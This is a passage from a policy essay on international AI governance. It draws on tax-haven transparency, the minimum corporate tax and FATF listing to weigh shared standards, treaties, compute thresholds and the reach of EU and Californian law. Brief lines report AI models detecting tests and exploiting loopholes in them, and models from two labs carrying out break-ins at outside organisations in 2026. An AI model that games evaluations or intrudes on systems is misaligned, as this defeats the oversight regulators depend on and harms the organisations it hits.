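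Denmark also has a well-funded tax authority, and evaders there had good reason to expect it to use the reports. For South Africa, Johannesen, Larsen and Riedel (2026) examined reports on a million foreign accounts in *Does global financial transparency improve tax compliance in developing countries*. Declared foreign income rose sharply when the exchange began and stayed higher, but it remained far below the income shown in the banks' reports. People who did not declare their income ran only a modest risk of detection. The South African authorities had the information but still needed staff and systems to act on it.

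### What the reports leave out

According to Parrinello, havens worldwide report about 40% less wealth under the CRS than researchers estimate they hold. The shortfall varies a lot by country. *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy* (Boas, Collin and colleagues, 2026) puts coverage at 38% to 93% in the countries with the most detailed data.

The 40% shortfall is consistent with the Danish result because the two figures use different baselines. The Danish study compares hidden wealth with what would have been hidden without the CRS, while the worldwide figure compares reported wealth with an estimate of all financial wealth in havens. Such estimates are uncertain, and some of the wealth missing from the reports may belong to people who declare it anyway.

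Bomare and Collin (2025), in *When Bankers Become Informants*, used leaked records from an Isle of Man bank to study gaps in reporting. The records covered about 4,500 customers with more than 37,000 accounts. Of the wealth held by residents of countries taking part in automatic exchange, 81% fell outside the bank's own duty to report. The rules passed that duty to other firms, such as investment advisers and companies that set up trusts. Some customers control the firm and are in effect responsible for reporting themselves.

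Of the remaining 19%, the bank appears to have reported about half. Loopholes exempted another 32% of it. For example, banks don't have to report an older account held by a company if it contains less than $250,000. The bank apparently left out the last 18% even though Bomare and Collin thought it was reportable, but they may have misread the rules or lacked information that the bank had. By contrast, the bank reported close to 100% of accounts in a person's own name.

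This was only one bank, and the other firms may have reported some of the 81%. But the weakness is general, because rich customers often hold wealth through companies. Parrinello reports that companies and other legal entities held 3% of the accounts but 48% of the wealth in data from 16 countries, which Boas, Collin and colleagues (2025) compiled in *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS*. In Denmark and Britain, the authorities could match only about 60% of the investment-holding entities in the reports to their real owners.

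Some people moved their wealth into assets the CRS didn't cover. Parrinello cites an estimate that around $45 billion, or about 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, went into British property. Others bought citizenship in another country so that their bank might report to that country instead of the one where they live. Governments are now extending automatic exchange to cryptocurrency and, in fewer countries, to property.

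### Havens that joined but didn't enforce

A haven can also join the CRS and do little to make its banks comply. It has no tax of its own at stake, and its banks may lose customers if they report accurately. Alstadsæter, Casi and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in Information*, rated how strictly havens enforced the rules and compared the ratings with bank transfers to Norway. They looked at accounts in one haven whose direct owner was in another, such as a Swiss account belonging to a Panamanian company. People often used such accounts to hide who owned the money, which the CRS was meant to reveal.

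After tax havens with strong enforcement began collecting data under the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), transfers from accounts there to Norway rose by as much as 73%. Transfers did not rise from havens that had adopted the same standard but enforced it weakly.

The receiving country mattered too. In a separate comparison, haven deposits fell almost twice as much among residents of countries with highly digitised tax administrations as among residents of less digitised ones. Governments don't adopt strict enforcement at random, and richer countries can usually afford more of it, so some other difference may explain part of these results. Alstadsæter and colleagues repeated the analysis without the richest countries and got similar results.

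The cybercrime convention had a similar result, with attacks falling only in countries that had accepted its duties without reservations. A tax haven can weaken its duties without a formal reservation by hiring few inspectors, which is much harder for other governments to notice. The OECD does review its members' and partners' performance. In an assessment that Boas and colleagues cite in the Danish study, 36% of the 101 jurisdictions reviewed were not fully compliant.

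Godar and Vergara report in *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* that offshore wealth stayed at about 7% of the world's household financial wealth from 2001 to 2023. More of it may now be declared, but it has been moving away from Switzerland and towards Asian centres, Britain and the United States. A move to the United States is the greater worry for tax authorities because that country, unlike Britain and the main Asian centres, does not take part in the CRS.

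### FATCA, the American alternative

In 2010, before the CRS existed, the U.S. Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA). The law requires foreign financial institutions to report accounts held by American taxpayers, according to the Treasury's *Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act* page.

American inspectors can't enter a bank in Zurich to enforce US law, but most large banks receive payments from the United States, such as dividends on American shares. Under FATCA, a foreign institution that doesn't register and agree to report faces a 30% withholding tax on certain payments from American sources, according to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. The American firm making the payment withholds the tax, so the United States enforces the law entirely at home.

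Suppose a foreign bank receives $100 million a year in such payments and earns $5 million from American clients with undeclared accounts. Refusing to report those clients would protect the $5 million but cost the bank up to $30 million a year. It would do better to report them or close their accounts, and some banks did stop accepting American customers.

Almost all foreign financial institutions agreed to report. Privacy laws in many countries would have barred banks from sending customer data to the US government, so those countries' governments signed agreements that resolved the conflict. Under most of these agreements, banks report to their own government, which passes the data on. Parrinello counts agreements with 113 countries by 2022. Bomare and Collin estimate that the accounts reported in 2018 held roughly $4 trillion.

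Casi and colleagues also cite research on FATCA's side effects, which found that some Americans moved money into assets the law doesn't cover, such as property and art, and that more people gave up their citizenship.

Other countries got much less in return. In the U.S. government's template for the agreements, *Model 1A IGA Reciprocal, Preexisting TIEA or DTC* (2014), both sides speak of improving compliance through "mutual assistance in tax matters". According to FM magazine's *US releases model intergovernmental agreement to fight tax evasion*, the reciprocal version offered partners the information the United States already collected on their residents' accounts, along with a commitment to pursue more. Collecting more would have required new legislation, and The Tax Adviser (2016) reported that Congress had not acted.

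The reports Denmark receives under FATCA can include interest and dividends but needn't give the account balance. The template also doesn't require the United States to say who controls a company that holds an account. A Dane with savings in an American bank may therefore appear in the Danish authority's data, but probably won't if they hold the savings through an American company.

FATCA nevertheless helped bring about the CRS. Casi and colleagues describe how other governments saw what the United States was getting and asked for the same information about their own residents. Banks had already agreed to identify and report on foreign customers, so extending this to more countries was easier than starting from nothing. Britain first made a similar arrangement with its own dependencies and overseas territories, including the Isle of Man and the Cayman Islands, and the CRS later replaced it.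 The shared minimum standard might have come much later if the United States had not first used its own reach over foreign banks.

The United States prompted the standard but then stayed outside it. In 2009 the G20 got promises from 42 havens in five days because each of them depended on access to larger economies. Nobody has comparable leverage over the United States, which makes it a very different hold-out from Cyprus or Panama. The EU could in principle withhold tax on payments to American banks that refused to report, but European banks need dollars and American customers, and Washington could respond with its own penalties. Proposals to certify countries' AI rules and penalise those that fail would face the same difficulty.

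### The 15% minimum tax

Exchanging account information does little to stop multinational companies from using tax havens, because they often do so legally and openly. A group can place its patents in a haven subsidiary and have its other subsidiaries pay royalties to use them. Most of the group's taxable profit then appears in the haven, even if few people work there.

In October 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed that multinationals with annual revenue of €750 million or more should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each place they operate. If a multinational pays less somewhere, a government collects the difference as a "top-up" tax.

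Suppose a group earns €100 million in a haven that taxes profits at 3%. It is 12 percentage points short, so it owes another €12 million. (The real calculation first deducts an allowance for staff, buildings and equipment in the haven.) Three rules determine who collects:

1. The haven may collect the €12 million itself through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it doesn't, the country where the group's parent company is based collects it, under the income inclusion rule.
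3. If that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the undertaxed profits rule. They divide it according to how many of the group's employees and how much of its physical property each of them has.

The group pays €15 million in total whichever rule applies. The haven can no longer offer it a lower bill, and if the haven doesn't collect the €12 million, other governments will. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one at 15% for large multinationals from 2025. Ireland and Switzerland, which had long attracted companies with low rates, added top-up taxes.

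In Elsayyad and Konrad's model, each closure makes staying open more profitable for the remaining havens, which is why the last one is so expensive to close. Under the undertaxed profits rule, the last haven gains much less from staying open, because the profits that companies report there no longer escape tax. Other countries can apply the rule without paying the haven to close or persuading it to sign anything.

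The rule works because a multinational has staff and property in the countries that want to collect the tax. It would not work against an individual with one secret account, or against an anonymous seller of AI images who has nothing in the victim's country. Havens can also still compete in other ways. The allowance for staff and property lets companies with real operations in a low-tax country pay less, and a government can collect the 15% and return some of it as subsidies, most obviously through the tax credits that get favourable treatment in the calculation.

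### The exemption for American companies

The Biden administration supported the 2021 agreement, but Congress never adopted the rules. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States. That spring, Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors and companies from countries that applied the undertaxed profits rule to American groups. In June, the other G7 countries agreed to support an exemption for those groups, and Congress dropped the retaliatory tax.

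In January 2026 the wider group of more than 140 countries working on the minimum tax accepted the exemption. Multinationals with an American parent company can now avoid both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule, the two main rules that let one country tax profits made in another. They must still pay domestic top-up taxes, so an American company in Ireland pays Ireland's 15%.

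The United States argued that its companies already face a minimum tax at home on their foreign profits. But that tax applies to a group's foreign profits as a whole, so high taxes in one country can make up for none in another. For example, a group might earn €100 million in a country with a 28% tax and another €100 million in a haven with no tax. Its average rate would be 14%, which is about enough to avoid the American charge. Under the international rules, it would owe €15 million on the haven profits.

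The exemption therefore matters most in havens that don't collect a top-up tax. Before the deal, other countries would have collected the tax instead. Now, if a haven's customers are mainly American groups, those groups may keep most of the money, which gives the haven some reason not to introduce a top-up tax, or even to repeal an existing one. The deal could also make the United States a more attractive base for multinationals' parent companies, although moving a parent company usually brings tax costs.

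The deal may still have been better for the other governments than the alternatives. They kept their domestic top-up taxes and avoided a fight over trade and investment that could have ended the whole agreement. In the game that Lancieri and colleagues describe, a government tolerates evasion when the threat of retaliation makes enforcement more harmful than the evasion. Bermuda could not threaten retaliation, and it introduced the tax.

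## Could shared minimum standards close the gaps for AI?

Under the new tax standards, most havens agreed to report foreigners' accounts, but the United States stayed out of one standard and got an exemption from part of the other. Supporters of shared AI standards want small states to cooperate as the havens did, and large states to take part too. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) set out one of the most detailed plans in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Most of them are academics, and two worked at Microsoft.

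Supporters of shared minimum standards argue that a national safety law can't protect a country's own people, because anyone can copy a model or use it from abroad. They also warn of a race to the bottom. But governments have enough interests in common to agree on a minimum. No government wants a chatbot to help terrorists make a biological weapon. Countries with leading developers want those companies to keep selling abroad, while other countries want access to the technology and can't all afford expert regulators.

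Companies also have reasons to support minimum standards. One set of rules costs less to follow than many, and a company already under strict rules wants its rivals to follow them too. A single disaster could turn the public against the whole industry, as Chernobyl did with nuclear power.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization, which would write minimum standards with national regulators, companies and researchers. It would then audit governments and certify countries that had put the standards into their own law and could enforce them. National regulators would inspect the companies, although a small country could ask the organisation to do the technical work.

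As an example, the standards could require each country to issue three kinds of licence:

- for training and releasing any model that takes more than 10²⁴ calculations to train;
- for companies that train models with large amounts of computing power;
- for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not serve unlicensed developers.

The data-centre licence would help control developers who rent chips abroad, as Chinese companies did in Malaysia. To get a certificate, Malaysia would have to stop its data centres from serving unlicensed foreign customers.

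Trade limits would penalise countries without a certificate. Certified countries would refuse products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones, and would stop exporting advanced chips to them. A stricter version would require countries to put these limits into law to be certified. Governments often leave it to others to punish a rule-breaker, because punishing is expensive and loses them goodwill. Under the stricter version, a government would have to change its own law to avoid applying the penalties. Trager and colleagues cite research which found that treaties enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims.

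Whether a small country joined the shared standards would depend on how well customs officers could trace AI in a product. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the country earns $200 million a year from developers who came for its lax rules, and exports $3 billion of goods and services made with their AI. If a ban caught all those exports, the country would lose far more than it earns from the developers. If officers could identify only 5% of them, it would lose $150 million and do better by staying out.

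Tracing would often fail, since a car part designed with an AI model looks like any other car part. A company could also build its product on a downloaded open-weight model without telling anyone. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. Chips are easier to control, because two developers can't use the same chip at once and a factory can record who bought it.

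The plan would certify countries partly to protect secrets. Foreign inspectors inside a leading laboratory might learn techniques that criminals or the inspectors' own governments could use. Under the plan, American officials would inspect American laboratories, and international auditors would assess those officials. The auditors could therefore miss a regulator that has good laws but doesn't enforce them.

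### What aviation, shipping and banking show

The plan is modelled on three existing bodies. One, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits how well governments supervise their airlines. If the American aviation regulator finds that a country falls short of the organisation's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. Another, the International Maritime Organization, also audits governments, and ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that fail. Port inspections partly address Nussbaum's worry about flags of convenience, because a ship registered in Liberia can still be inspected where it docks.

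The third body, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), is a closer comparison because money, like AI models, can cross borders electronically without passing through a port. The G7 countries founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering. It reviews countries' laws and how well they work in practice, and puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" or, in the worst cases, a "black list". Banks elsewhere then examine payments from those countries more closely or refuse them.

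The lists have led countries to change their laws. In 2000 and 2001 the FATF named 23 jurisdictions, and all of them had reformed enough to leave its list by late 2006. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries were quicker to criminalise the financing of terrorism. Two economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing cut the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Some of those countries may have been losing investors anyway, but even half that loss would give a government a strong reason to act.

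The lists have had much less effect on money laundering itself. The FATF reported in 2022 that 52% of the countries it assessed had adequate laws for identifying a company's real owners, but only 9% were applying them effectively. Cambodia left the grey list in February 2023 while scam compounds were operating there. Myanmar has been on the black list since October 2022, and scam compounds have kept operating there too, some in areas the government doesn't control.

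The lists also work better on small countries than on large ones. Three political scientists, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, posed as consultants and emailed about 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. They reported in 2012 that firms in tax havens were more likely to ask for proper identification than firms in rich countries. American firms were among the least strict. The United States later required companies to report their owners to the government, but exempted American companies in 2025. The FATF has never put the United States on either list.

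An AI version would probably have similar results. Small countries that depend on foreign trade would pass the required laws, and some would then do little to enforce them. The two countries that matter most for frontier development could refuse at less risk to themselves.

### Misuse: what most countries already condemn

A standard against misuse needs less new agreement, because most countries already punish the underlying acts. Fraud and extortion are crimes nearly everywhere. More than 170 countries have joined a UN protocol from 2000 that requires them to criminalise child sexual abuse images.

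The UN Convention against Cybercrime could add to shared minimum standards. Its offences include hacking, online fraud, child sexual abuse material, grooming, and sharing intimate images without consent. It doesn't treat AI separately, so an AI-assisted crime is covered only if it fits one of the general definitions.

| Misuse | Does the convention cover it? | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking with an AI agent | Yes, if someone intended it | Break-ins that nobody intended |
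| Fraud with a cloned voice | Yes | Governments that won't act against scammers |
| AI-made child abuse images | Yes | A country may exclude images of children who don't exist |
| Sharing a fake nude of an adult | Doubtful | The definition describes a private recording |
| Selling a nudification tool | Not as an offence of its own | The offence of supplying criminal tools covers only hacking tools |
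| Political deepfakes | No | Countries disagree about what to ban |

The convention's most serious omission is fake nudes. It defines an intimate image as a visual recording that was private at the time of recording. A nudification service fabricates the nudity, so a defendant could argue that no private recording existed. Countries can adopt a wider definition, but a country that adopts only the minimum may leave these services legal. The EU's 2026 ban goes much further because it covers the tools themselves.

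For fraud and hacking, the convention's duties to help other countries matter more than its list of crimes. Members must preserve electronic evidence, share it and keep a contact point open around the clock. The 2001 cybercrime convention seemed to deter attacks only in countries that had joined without reservations, so exemptions from the new convention could matter a great deal. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, Qatar has already declared that it isn't bound by Articles 14, 15 and 16, which cover child abuse material, grooming and intimate images. Qatar bans all pornography, so it is an unlikely haven for such images, but a foreign prosecutor can't rely on these articles when asking Qatar for help.

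The convention also needs more countries to ratify it. Seventy-two countries signed when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, according to CADE Project's *UN Convention against Cybercrime opens for signature in Hanoi*, but signing doesn't bind them to its duties. The convention takes effect 90 days after the 40th country ratifies it. Viet Nam became only the third to ratify in April 2026, according to Viet Nam News' *Viet Nam deposits instrument of ratification for UN Convention against Cybercrime*. The United States didn't sign in Hanoi and told The Record that it was still reviewing the text.

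### The human rights objection

Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and many other groups opposed the convention. It lets governments ask one another for electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if it was committed without a computer. Insulting the monarchy in Thailand, for example, carries up to 15 years in prison. The critics fear that governments will use the convention to pursue journalists and political opponents who have fled abroad, and that security researchers who look for flaws in software could face hacking charges.

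A government may refuse a request if it believes the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions, and under the convention's own terms, nothing in it permits the suppression of human rights. These safeguards depend on the host government wanting to use them, so they do little for a dissident whose host government is friendly with the requesting government. The two governments could already cooperate without a treaty, but the convention gives them a routine procedure and makes the request look respectable.

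A treaty limited to child abuse images, fraud and hacking would carry less of this risk, but it might have attracted fewer votes at the UN, where some governments wanted a much longer list of crimes.

### Rules for developers: a treaty and twenty governments

Governments have agreed on much less about what AI developers must do. The Council of Europe's AI convention, opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI. It requires governments to ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each government may either apply the same duties or take other suitable measures. The convention doesn't cover national defence, and it mostly leaves out research before release. It has no court or penalties, but its members will meet to discuss how they are carrying it out.

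By mid-June 2026 the Council of Europe's AI convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. To take effect, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's 46 member states. The EU isn't a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The EU also said it would apply the convention to companies through the AI Act, which already binds them. A country without such a law would have to do more, but could meet the convention's terms without requiring safety tests of frontier models.

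National rules show the same mixture of broad agreement and weak duties. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the EU and 19 other places that influence how people use AI but have no frontier developer. They looked for rules in four areas:

- assessing serious risks;
- testing models;
- banning certain uses or abilities, and detecting breaches;
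- reporting serious incidents.

Sixteen of the twenty governments had provisions in at least three areas, so they largely agree on which topics to cover. They disagree on almost everything else, including whom the rules bind and what happens if someone breaks them. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Most of the responsible bodies had been set up earlier for other purposes, and almost none of those that evaluate models could act on what they found. Bans covered how people use AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do. Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

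The 22% figure makes these governments look less active than they are, because Schwab and colleagues also counted strategies and draft laws, which can't bind anyone yet. Kenya and Nigeria, for instance, are drafting some of the most demanding duties in the sample. Counting provisions also gives a minor reporting rule the same weight as a major prohibition. But the lack of a duty to evaluate models doesn't depend on how provisions are counted, and that is the duty a minimum standard for frontier developers would most need.

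These results also suggest what compliance on paper could look like. Eleven of the twenty had at least one provision in all four areas, so a lenient auditor could call their systems complete. Only five had more than one provision in each area.

### Slow treaties and a choice of venues

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of other treaties to ask whether a single world body should handle AI. Negotiations among many countries tend to be slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In talks that began in 1986, 125 countries took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. The UN began work on its cybercrime treaty in 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and the treaty may not become binding until several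 more generations of AI models have been released.

Negotiators can attract more countries by asking less of them. Cihon and colleagues point out that the drafters of the 2015 Paris climate agreement kept most of its targets non-binding so that an American president could join without Senate approval. The United States later left anyway, leaving the other members with the weaker agreement.

Governments, like companies, can shop for a forum, by moving a subject to an international body that suits them or by creating a new one. Rich countries moved intellectual property from a UN trade body, where poorer countries had more influence, first to a specialised agency and then to the World Trade Organization. Russia refused to join the 2001 cybercrime convention, which Western countries had largely shaped, and promoted a UN treaty instead.

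Forum shopping sometimes helps countries agree on shared standards. In the 1990s, supporters of a ban on landmines gave up on a slow UN conference and wrote a separate treaty without the countries that objected. Campaigners frustrated by UN talks on autonomous weapons have threatened to do the same. However, the United States led most of the successful examples of forum shopping. Small countries can rarely make others follow them to a new venue.

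Trager and colleagues propose reducing the delay by starting with a small group of countries and admitting others later. This approach suits misuse reasonably well, since any two countries benefit when their police help each other. For frontier models, whether it works depends on which countries join first.

### Frontier models: few countries, but difficult ones

Schwab and colleagues note that developers in the United States and China build most of the leading AI models. If those two governments agreed on a standard and enforced it, the standard would cover most frontier development without a UN vote. Companies in a few other places, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, supply the chips or the machines that make them. If those governments joined, the group could deny any new regulatory haven the equipment for a very large training run.

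The small number also gives the United States and China a veto each, because nobody could credibly threaten to cut either of them off from AI. Trager and colleagues warn that if a key country left their stricter system, others might follow until only the voluntary version, or nothing, was left. Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House report that predicts meaningful coordination only after an AI crisis that crosses borders.

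Both governments do have a reason to agree on something, because neither wants a small group to threaten it with a weapon designed by AI. Trager and colleagues mention open-weight models as one way this could happen, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek release many of the best ones. A standard strict enough to address that danger would therefore require more from China than a promise to test its models.

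### Could anyone check?

Inspectors can look for large training runs because these need many chips. Suppose a modern chip performs about 400 trillion useful calculations a second. A data centre with 1,000 chips would reach the plan's example threshold of 10²⁴ calculations in about 29 days. The threshold in California's SB 53 is a hundred times higher, at 10²⁶, and reaching it in the same time would take 100,000 chips. A site of that size uses as much electricity as a city and is hard to hide from a government that looks for it.

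The lower threshold is much easier to evade. A developer could divide the work among four data centres with 900 chips each, all below the licensing limit, and finish in about eight days if the connections between them were fast enough. Trager and colleagues suggest tracking who owns each chip and requiring data centres to report customers who may be splitting a training run. Their threshold would also need to change regularly, because better methods let developers achieve the same result with fewer calculations.

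The number of calculations used to train a model is also becoming a less reliable indicator of how dangerous it is. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, such as using more computing power for each answer. These techniques could make a model dangerous even if its training fell below the threshold.

Checking whether a model is safe is harder than finding out that it exists. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to detect tests and exploit loopholes in them. An auditor who reads in a regulator's reports that a laboratory passed could therefore still be wrong about how its model behaves in use.

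A standard for frontier AI would probably be most reliable if it began with things outsiders can verify, such as registers of chips and large data centres, reports of serious incidents, and rules for protecting models from theft. It could add required test results as the tests improve.

### The case for keeping rules different

Some differences between countries' laws are worth keeping, partly because nobody yet knows which AI rules work. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in ineffective measures, while governments that wait may leave people unprotected. Coordination makes ineffective measures harder to undo, because a country can repeal a bad law in a year, but changing an international standard may require the consent of a hundred governments. The 1987 treaty that protected the ozone layer encouraged manufacturers to use replacement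 gases that turned out to warm the climate. Cihon and colleagues use this as an example of poor coordination between environmental bodies, but it also shows that a mistake in a successful treaty can last a long time.

Countries also disagree for good reasons about free speech, privacy and how much risk to accept. Lancieri and colleagues' idea of "benign fragmentation" allows for these differences. If Minnesota bans a kind of image that the EU allows with consent, people can compare the results of the two rules.

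Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a system meant to let each country set its own goals while sharing expertise across borders. A government would set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars, and license private regulators. Companies would have to buy supervision from one of these regulators, which would compete to invent better and cheaper ways of checking. A regulator could hold licences in many countries and adjust its service to each country's goals, and governments could accept tests done under another country's licence. Clark works at Anthropic, a company these regulators would supervise.

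The private regulators would depend on fees from the companies they supervise, as Curaçao's master licence holders did, so companies could shop for the most lenient one. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark propose that the government audit the private regulators and license only those that achieve its goals. That could work for fraudulent payments or car accidents, which happen often enough to measure.

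Judging private regulators by their results would work badly for rare disasters. Suppose the companies under a strict regulator have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those under a lax one have a 1% chance. After five years, the strict regulator has a 99.5% chance of a clean record and the lax one has a 95% chance. The government would probably see two clean records, and companies would prefer the lax regulator because it is cheaper. For frontier models, then, the government would also have to judge how the private regulators work, which requires much of the expertise it had hoped to get from them.

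Differences between rules also make compliance harder. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, a report funded by Google's charitable arm, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) describe companies that don't know which of the many laws, standards and principles to follow, or whom to hire to check their compliance. They recommend "interoperability", in which countries keep their own laws but reuse the same definitions and technical standards. They expect this to help new companies enter the market and to give multinationals less room for forum shopping.

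Objections based on local choice are much weaker when the minimum standard covers very little. A ban on AI-made sexual images of real children prevents no legitimate policy experiment, and a country that adopts it can still decide for itself about satire, adult content or driverless cars. A detailed code for training frontier models would restrict far more choices, based on weaker evidence about what works.

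## Could one jurisdiction's reach close the gaps for AI?

A shared standard needs the consent of governments that may prefer to stay outside it, but a large jurisdiction can sometimes spread its rules on its own. In 1970 the US Congress let California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country, and in 1990 it tightened the national limits to match California's. Four years later, twelve eastern states asked to adopt California's newer limits. Josephson's *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* takes this history from the political scientist David Vogel, who named the "California effect" in 1995. Anu Bradford later described a "Brussels effect" for EU law.

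Both effects can be de facto, meaning that companies follow the strict rule everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making two. They can also be de jure, meaning that other governments copy the rule into their own law.

Supporters of this approach say that a treaty takes years and needs signatures from the governments that profit from weak rules, while the legislature of a large market can act alone. Companies then follow the same rule abroad to save money, which gives some protection to people in countries without expert regulators. AI seems well suited to this approach because a few companies train the leading models and most of them want the same rich customers. A treaty can still follow, as the Common Reporting Standard followed FATCA.

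### Access to the European market

The AI Act covers foreign companies that sell in Europe and those whose AI systems produce output that people use there. According to Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the rule on output is partly meant to stop companies from sending European data abroad, processing it with AI and sending only the results back.

The rule's literal wording covers much more. If someone makes a picture with an Indian AI service and a friend posts it where Europeans can see it, the service could come under the Act. The Commission's guidelines say that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use in Europe shouldn't be enough on its own to bring a service under the Act. But Slaughter and May point to other guidance suggesting that a ban on European use in the terms of service may not protect the provider.

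The Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules for providers of general-purpose models (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). National authorities can ask it to act. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, argues that this avoids the fragmentation that slowed enforcement of the GDPR. Very few people can test a frontier model, and 27 national authorities would have competed to hire them. The drawback is that no national authority can take over if the Commission hesitates.

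Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from these companies. If the documents aren't enough, it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require the company to provide access, including to source code. It can then order the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. A company can also offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and take no further action.

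The European Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions with companies and to keep its formal powers in reserve. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026 are the first serious test of this approach. Stanciuc reported that the Commission's October requests for information also asked whether the models had hit any organisations based in the EU. Hugging Face, one of the victims, has its headquarters in New York and a large office in Paris. OpenAI and Anthropic both replied to the requests, whereas Clearview AI, which has nothing to lose in Europe, has mostly ignored its European regulators.

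By early December, almost five months after OpenAI disclosed its incident, the Commission was preparing formal investigations but hadn't opened them. A decision may take much longer. The Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act within months of the rules taking effect, but didn't fine the company until December 2025, two years later. Christoph adds that the unit supervising the most capable models is small, and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation to expand the supervisory staff to at least 160 by 2030.

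### When do companies apply a rule everywhere?

Bradford gives five conditions for the Brussels effect, which Josephson applies to California. A frontier developer and an anonymous image site meet them very differently:

| Condition | What it requires | Frontier developer | Anonymous image site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market size | Leaving costs more than obeying | Europe has many paying customers | The site can lose Europe and keep most of its visitors |
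| Regulatory capacity | The regulator can find and punish violations | Strong powers, few experts | Often nobody knows who the owner is |
| Strict standards | Legislators want demanding rules | The AI Act, parts of it postponed | A ban on the service itself |
| Inelastic target | Moving doesn't avoid the rule | Its customers stay in Europe | It can serve them from anywhere |
| Non-divisibility | One version costs less than two | Depends on the rule | Blocking a country is cheap |

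For large developers, the last condition often decides the outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaving Europe would cost a developer 100 a year, and that following a European rule worldwide would cost 8 because some customers elsewhere dislike the rule. The developer will apply the rule everywhere if a separate European version costs 20, but only in Europe if that version is just a filter that costs 1.

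Rules about models are more likely to spread to other countries than rules about features. Slaughter and May point out that running a different model for each region often takes too much computing power to be practical. But a company can easily switch off a feature for users in one country, as X did when it restricted Grok's image editing.

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Bradford's theory to AI in 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal. They tentatively predicted that parts of the Act would spread in both forms. They thought the de facto effect was most likely for large American companies selling systems that the Act calls "high-risk", such as software for screening job applicants.

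That prediction remains untested. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The rules on labelling AI-made content offer some early evidence. Slaughter and May treat Anthropic's new watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the model's word choices, as a change made worldwide to comply with EU law. Anthropic says readers can't notice it, but many users objected to a legal requirement influencing the text at all. Apple and Meta, by contrast, withheld some AI features from Europe, although mainly because of other EU laws. There are also signs of the de jure form. Much like the EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act puts extra duties on "high-impact" systems and requires some foreign companies to appoint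 a local representative. Korean legislators had certainly seen the EU's law, but the resemblance doesn't prove that they copied it.

Josephson made separate forecasts for three kinds of Californian law:

- Safety duties for any model trained on Californians' personal data had about an 80% chance of spreading. Developers can't reliably separate Californians' data from everyone else's, and retraining a model is expensive.
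- Duties triggered by the amount of computing used in training had about a 20% chance. A developer could save a copy of the model before training crossed the threshold and sell that weaker version in California. Josephson also doubted that the public wanted such a law.
- Rules like those in the EU's proposal had about an 80% chance, partly because Brussels and California would reinforce each other.

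California then passed the kind of law that Josephson thought least likely to spread. SB 53 puts its main duties on large developers whose training runs exceed a computing threshold. They must publish their safety policies, which anyone in the world can read. No developer is known to have avoided the law by selling Californians a model with less training, and New York adopted a similar law in December 2025. Josephson's 20% estimate now looks too low. But SB 53 is cheap to follow, so its spread is weak evidence of whether companies would apply an expensive rule worldwide.

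### Control of exports

The United States has more direct power over the developers that work there. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An executive order that month had called only for a voluntary arrangement in which the government would see the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said it didn't create a licensing requirement, but an October analysis in Lawfare argues that the government now has one in practice.

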